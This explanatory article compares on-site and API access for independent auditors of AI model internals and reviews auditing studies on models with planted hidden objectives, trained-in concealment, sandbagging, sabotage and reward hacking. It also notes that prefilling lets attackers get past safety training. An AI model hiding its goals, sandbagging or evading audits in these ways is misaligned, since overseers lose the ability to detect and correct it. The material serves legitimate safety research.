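If Anthropic's risk team can read Claude's activations, METR's team presumably can too. Anthropic has the tools, since its researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations when they audited the model. METR would still have to choose to use these tools, and it has many other things to examine.

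Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as computing and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are meant to see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic also wants them to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially.

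METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

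#### Would Anthropic redact findings about internals?

Some findings about a model's internals would reveal its architecture, which Anthropic would probably treat as commercially sensitive. For example, if METR trained a probe for deception and reported that it worked best at layer 40 of 80, it would disclose the number of layers. Publishing the probe's direction would disclose how many dimensions the residual stream has, because the direction has the same number.

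METR could avoid both problems by writing that the probe worked best halfway through the model and leaving out the direction. Anthropic's own researchers described the layers this way when they published their work on the Claude model with a hidden motive. They have also published many other findings about Claude's internals, so the company evidently doesn't consider such findings secret in themselves.

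Findings about the causes of a behaviour would be harder to publish. If METR found that a direction for reward hacking grew stronger after a certain stage of training, the most useful part of the result would be a description of that stage, which is training information. METR could still publish the conclusion, but other researchers would have little to check it against.

### OpenAI's four agreements

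OpenAI's earlier terms were much stricter. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that outside testers received early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the raw chain of thought. OpenAI reviewed and approved whatever they published. Under its contracts, the outputs of unreleased models and any work based on them were confidential.

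In September 2026, OpenAI set out new principles for outside assessors. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company wants assessors to have "grey box access" when they test its safeguards, for instance against jailbreaks. The term is loose and need not include access to activations. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

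On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work on its premises. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement. The table combines this with Transluce's account.

| Organisation | Subject | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, contact with researchers |
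| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, and alignment | Access to model internals through Goodfire's own platform |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and evaluation runs, monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety documents |

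OpenAI and METR have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor its models.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

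Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and its pilot runs for six weeks from early December:

- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace.
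- Transluce controls the content of its report, although OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted findings.

The right to report refusals and describe the effect of redactions is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts. Researchers are still barred from publishing results about internal models, and the old contracts also kept work on unreleased models confidential unless OpenAI approved its release. This restriction matters because the Hugging Face attack involved an internal model, and a company's strongest models may stay internal for months.

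### Goodfire and the internals of OpenAI's models

Only Goodfire's agreement deals directly with model internals. Companies can run Goodfire's current product, Silico, on their own infrastructure. If that is the platform Goodfire brings, its researchers could study OpenAI's models without the weights leaving OpenAI.

OpenAI hasn't explained how the monitoring of training runs will work, but Goodfire's study of reward hacking suggests one method. Suppose its researchers find a direction for reward hacking in an early checkpoint and then run the same 1,000 coding tasks through later ones, with these average scores:

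| Checkpoint | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 |

OpenAI would know from the jump between checkpoints 2 and 3 which part of the training to examine. Text alone might not show the change if the model had also learned to hide its cheating. The researchers would need to test the direction on labelled examples from each checkpoint, because training can change how a model represents a concept, and that alone could raise the score.

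This experiment needs a series of checkpoints and knowledge of what happened between them, which an API for a released model couldn't provide. According to the January 2026 proposal for access levels AL1 to AL3, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's work may change that, depending on how much of the models OpenAI lets Goodfire use.

Goodfire's results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work progresses, but outsiders will have little way of knowing what it leaves out. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

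Refusing the offer is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire sells its tools to companies that build models, so it has more reason to keep OpenAI happy than a nonprofit that takes no payment. This makes its findings weaker evidence for the public that OpenAI's models are safe, though they are no less useful to OpenAI, where engineers can test them.

### Complaints that OpenAI promised more

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the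 four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Transluce agrees, describing its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, since nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and didn't mention Altman's promise.

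OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

There are good reasons for some of the limits. Charnock and colleagues point out that visitors may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their assessment, and could later take this knowledge to a competitor. They suggest supervision, contracts and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. But employees can also leave for competitors, and some face fewer restrictions than these evaluators would. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving evaluators the same access as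 employees who do similar work, and requiring the developer to explain each refusal.

Interpretability researchers need the right to run experiments more than they need the missing Slack messages. A researcher with activations, gradients and a choice of checkpoints could do most of the work described in earlier sections without the messages. Talking to the engineers would still save her time because they could tell her, for example, which checkpoints came before and after a change in training. Charnock and colleagues list white-box access to intermediate checkpoints among the things an evaluator of alignment might need. The published terms for Transluce and METR mention transcripts, chains of thought and samples, all of which are text.

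### On-site access compared with an API

An on-site team could in principle study a model in more depth than the users of any API described so far. It could use whatever tools the developer's staff have, including gradients and weights, and ask the people who built them how they work. It could also explore freely. For example, a researcher whose probe fails on dates could test an earlier layer the same afternoon, without submitting a new program for approval. In practice, the depth of access depends on the team's agreement with the developer. An API that returned one layer's activations would be more useful for training probes than working on-site at OpenAI with access only to transcripts.

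Very few people can work this way. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo's six at OpenAI will contribute 24 person-months in total. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. None of the organisations named so far is a university. Charnock and colleagues warn that few groups are qualified for such work and that it takes their staff away from other evaluations and research. An API takes effort to build, but each additional user requires little more than computing time.

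Neither arrangement makes researchers fully independent of the developer. An API provider can refuse applicants, monitor what they do and withdraw access, as Anthropic reserved the right to do in its steering preview. On-site researchers face similar controls as well as redactions, and they have to get along with their hosts. In its Hugging Face report, METR said its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged that this worry affected some of their judgement calls, but stood by their conclusions. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who don't work at the developer review the findings from time to time.

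On-site work is also hard to repeat. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. If METR reports that a probe detects deception in an unreleased checkpoint, another group can check this only if Anthropic has kept the checkpoint and invites that group in. With an API, anyone with an account could rerun the experiment as long as the provider kept the same model available.

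| | On-site programmes | An API for internals |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Up to everything that staff can use, but often much less | The operations the provider offers |
| Unreleased models and checkpoints | Yes, where the agreement allows | Only if the provider adds them |
| Number of researchers | A few small teams | Potentially hundreds or more |
| Independence | The developer can approve staff, decide on access and redact reports | The developer can choose users, monitor them and withdraw access |
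| Repeatability | Another team needs an invitation | Any user can repeat an experiment while the model is available |

A developer could make on-site findings easier to check by later offering part of the experiment through an API. For example, if METR trained a probe on a released Claude model, Anthropic could host the probe and let other researchers run it on their own text. They would see only the probe's scores, but they could measure how often it gave false alarms.

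## Whether internal access improves audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 for giving auditors more than black-box access. This would help only if auditors could learn things from a model's internals that they can't learn from its text. Researchers can test this by planting a flaw in a model, giving auditors different tools and counting how often they find the flaw with each one. So far, auditors have usually done better with the best black-box tools than with white-box ones, although in at least one audit the outputs were badly misleading and the activations were a better guide.

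### Anthropic's model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong with the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that objective. The teams weren't told what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four found the objective.

Three successes out of four are weak evidence about which tools mattered. Auditors vary in skill, and nobody can repeat the game, because they would already know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated it with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools, including an SAE.

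A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Extra attempts could account for much of this gain, because four independent tries with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were both key to winning. In one run, an agent used interpretability to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it.

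It is hard to separate what the SAE contributed from what the training data contributed. The training data included made-up documents that described the biases outright, so a good search could give an agent much of the answer. Much of the SAE's value came from the same documents, since it led agents to the motive only when its own training text included them. But agents with a natural language autoencoder later found the motive in some attempts without seeing the training data, so a better way of reading activations can partly replace access to that data.

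A real model's training data probably wouldn't include documents explaining its flaws, so searching that data would usually help less than it did here. Anthropic also developed its agents on the same game, which may have inflated their scores.

Anthropic has since rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data, so anyone can repeat the audit with whatever access they choose.

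### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

To test more than one model, Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviours include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Each behaviour has four versions, because the researchers planted it using either example conversations or 40,000 made-up documents about the model, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

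Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this second step, models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and that the stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 for each model.

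One black-box tool, prefilling, lets the auditor write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then continues. Another, user sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A third, text completion, has the model continue raw text with no chat formatting. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool in a basic form, where the agent wrote its own inputs, and a "scaffolded" form, where another model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the results.

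| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (chat only) | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, basic form | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
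| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The other four white-box tools were SAE features, the logit lens, a second kind of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All four did worse overall than the three scaffolded tools.

White-box tools helped most on the easiest targets. Among models with the weaker concealment, the tools raised agents' average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those trained on documents, but made almost no difference on those trained on conversations. On models with the stronger concealment, agents' success rate was between three and four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

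One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In a version with the weaker concealment, the agent found it in only one of 16 runs by chatting with the model. SAE features about AI governance helped the agent identify the behaviour and raised this to eight runs. Activation oracles raised it to 14, but scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't use internals, each reached 15.

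The other behaviour was the special praise for Anthropic's researchers, and no white-box tool helped the agent find it. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. That clue was enough for the agent to find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

The second case also shows a limit of the benchmark. The agent could not choose the text on which it read SAE features, logit-lens tokens or the oracle's answers. It received results for 50 generic prompts at a single layer, which may not reveal a behaviour that depends on who the user is. Ember let users read features on their own text, so AuditBench probably understates how much a service like Ember could help an auditor. AuditBench also didn't test probes trained by the auditor, activation patching or gradients.

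### Useful evidence that auditors didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output directly, without using an agent, for evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent.

The agent sometimes hardly used its tools, and it never tried basic text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering models towards honesty often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating. In other runs the agent saw the right evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

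Some of the white-box tools' poor results may therefore be due to Haiku 4.5, a small model. A specialist who knew what SAE features usually look like might have followed up on the contest features. But the black-box tools had the same problem until the researchers added scaffolding, and the researchers had already put the SAE and oracle outputs through several rounds of filtering.

Current activation oracles also give no reliable estimate of their own confidence, so an auditor can't tell which answers to believe. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested four and found that they were right on between 17% and 65% of samples. An oracle that is right a third of the time could still be useful if it reliably indicated which answers were likely to be correct.

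### A blind audit for hidden ability

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a different kind of game, in which the auditors had to detect sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models made by a red team. Two underperformed on purpose in some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that the red team had added to confuse the auditors.

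In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could prompt the models, read transcripts and run probes for deception, but couldn't train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five models correctly. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They got two right, one fewer than if they had called every model harmless.

The sandbaggers' answers revealed little because they looked like those of a weaker model. Probes on the activations were more informative, and correctly signalled deception in one of the two sandbaggers across many tests. But the probes also raised false alarms on harmless models, and the auditors couldn't easily tell which signals to trust.

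Training was more effective. After training on a single correct worked example from the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, but are less confident about using it for detection. The study had only one team of auditors and a few models, so its results can't give reliable error rates for any method.

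### Planted flaws compared with natural ones

All these audits depend on planted behaviours, which may be unusually easy for white-box tools to find because narrow training on one topic can leave traces of it throughout a model's activations. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to keep secrets, such as a particular word or the user's gender, and in an early draft the white-box tools did unrealistically well on the secret-word models. The researchers then retrained those models with ten times as much unrelated chat mixed in.

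After this correction, the logit lens and SAEs still helped the auditor in most settings, but less than black-box tools did. Prefilling and user sampling uncovered more than 90% of the secrets in two of the three model families. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the internal tools helped less because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case the secret may not be in the activations.

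Tests on models with planted flaws can also underestimate how well a method works, because training a flaw into a model may damage it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 models with quirks planted in several ways. The logit lens revealed the quirks more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. Tests on damaged models could therefore make the logit lens look worse than it would be on an undamaged commercial model. However, the models had only about a billion parameters, and a correlation across 19 of them doesn't prove that damage made the quirks harder to see.

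Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour that models showed on real users' prompts, rather than planting flaws. They then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) because of its parameter names. It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b.

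They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE. None of these tools improved its predictions on either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

A planted quirk often shows up as a concept that nothing in the prompt mentions. In the natural cases, the cause was in the prompt itself. The tools usually detected both this cause and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions included the connection in only 0.6% of cases.

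The study by Karvonen and colleagues is the best evidence against assuming that success on planted flaws will carry over, but it covers only tools that read activations. They excluded steering and patching because changing the model's internals would come close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. They also chose behaviours that a prompt edit could explain, so anyone with ordinary access could have found the answer by trying the edit.

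Auditors need access to internals most for questions that no prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, steering the model away from that suspicion brought out misaligned behaviour. But nobody knows the right answer in such cases, so auditors can't use them to measure how often the method would mislead.

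### Small open models and frontier models

Most of these comparisons used open-weight models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might hide things better or represent concepts more clearly. One method improves with size. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. The share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion.

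Anthropic has tested its full audit procedure on its own models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the three models weren't trained to hide their sabotage, and because the test covered the whole procedure, it doesn't show what internal access contributed.

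### Can outputs stand in for internals?

If a model's outputs revealed most of its internal structure, auditors would have little need for activations. A June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?*, tried to measure this on GPT-2. The experiment ran 100 short texts (1,539 tokens in all) through the model and calculated the variance and skewness of the logits at each token, along with the entropy of the resulting probabilities. A regression then used these three statistics to predict the activation's position along the direction in which activations varied most.

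The predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.36 with the true positions in early layers, 0.50 halfway through the model and 0.65 at layer 11 of 12. The post describes the last figure as 40% of the variance in the model's internal structure. That is wrong, because squaring a rank correlation doesn't give a share of variance, and the experiment covered one direction out of 768.

The high figure near the final layer is expected, because anyone with W_U and every logit could calculate the model's final vector almost exactly. The predictions were worse in the middle layers, which auditing tools mostly read.

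The method also wouldn't transfer easily to a closed model. It needs the full set of logits, which commercial APIs don't provide, and real activations to fit the regression. The evidence is weak. The link to the code is blank, and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against AI-written work.

### Which access operations the evidence favours

Auditors have had the most success when they could control the exact text that a model continues. This control allows prefilling, user sampling and text completion, which did best in both AuditBench and the experiments on secrets. It exposes no activations or weights, but an ordinary chat service may not offer it. Cywiński and colleagues call continuing a half-written user message a non-standard form of access. Developers have reason to restrict this control because attackers use prefilling to get past safety training, but they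 could enable it for approved auditors. Auditors would also need permission to sample in bulk, since the tools worked well only with scaffolding.

Fine-tuning restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapters led agents to the right answer on AuditBench 59% of the time, barely more than the 58.0% for scaffolded text completion. Training an adapter also required hundreds of other fine-tuned versions of the same model. On the open copy of Anthropic's model with the hidden objective, the adapter led the model to acknowledge 16 of its 52 biases, compared with two without it, but never the objective itself.

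The AI Security Institute notes that outside testers can't always train the models they test. A service like Tinker could let them do so while the developer keeps the weights. Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale of access in which AL2 adds fine-tuning and AL3 adds activations, so these experiments support moving from AL1 to AL2 more strongly than from AL2 to AL3.

Access to an earlier version of the model could also help. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces two ways to find what fine-tuning changed. One needs the difference between the two versions' weights, but the other needs only their logits, which a developer could provide at much less risk.

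There is a weaker case for reading activations, which are most useful as a second source of evidence when an auditor has reason to distrust the text, as with the sandbagging models. To get much out of them, she would need to choose the text herself and run the same probe on models known to be harmless to measure its false alarms. Steering has a similar role. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a good reason to offer it, but given the false confessions in AuditBench, the auditor would have to check any finding against the unsteered model.

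None of these experiments tested activation patching or attribution patching as auditing tools. Both methods can link a cause to a behaviour, which the activation-reading tools failed to do in Karvonen and colleagues' natural cases, so both would be good candidates for the next comparison.
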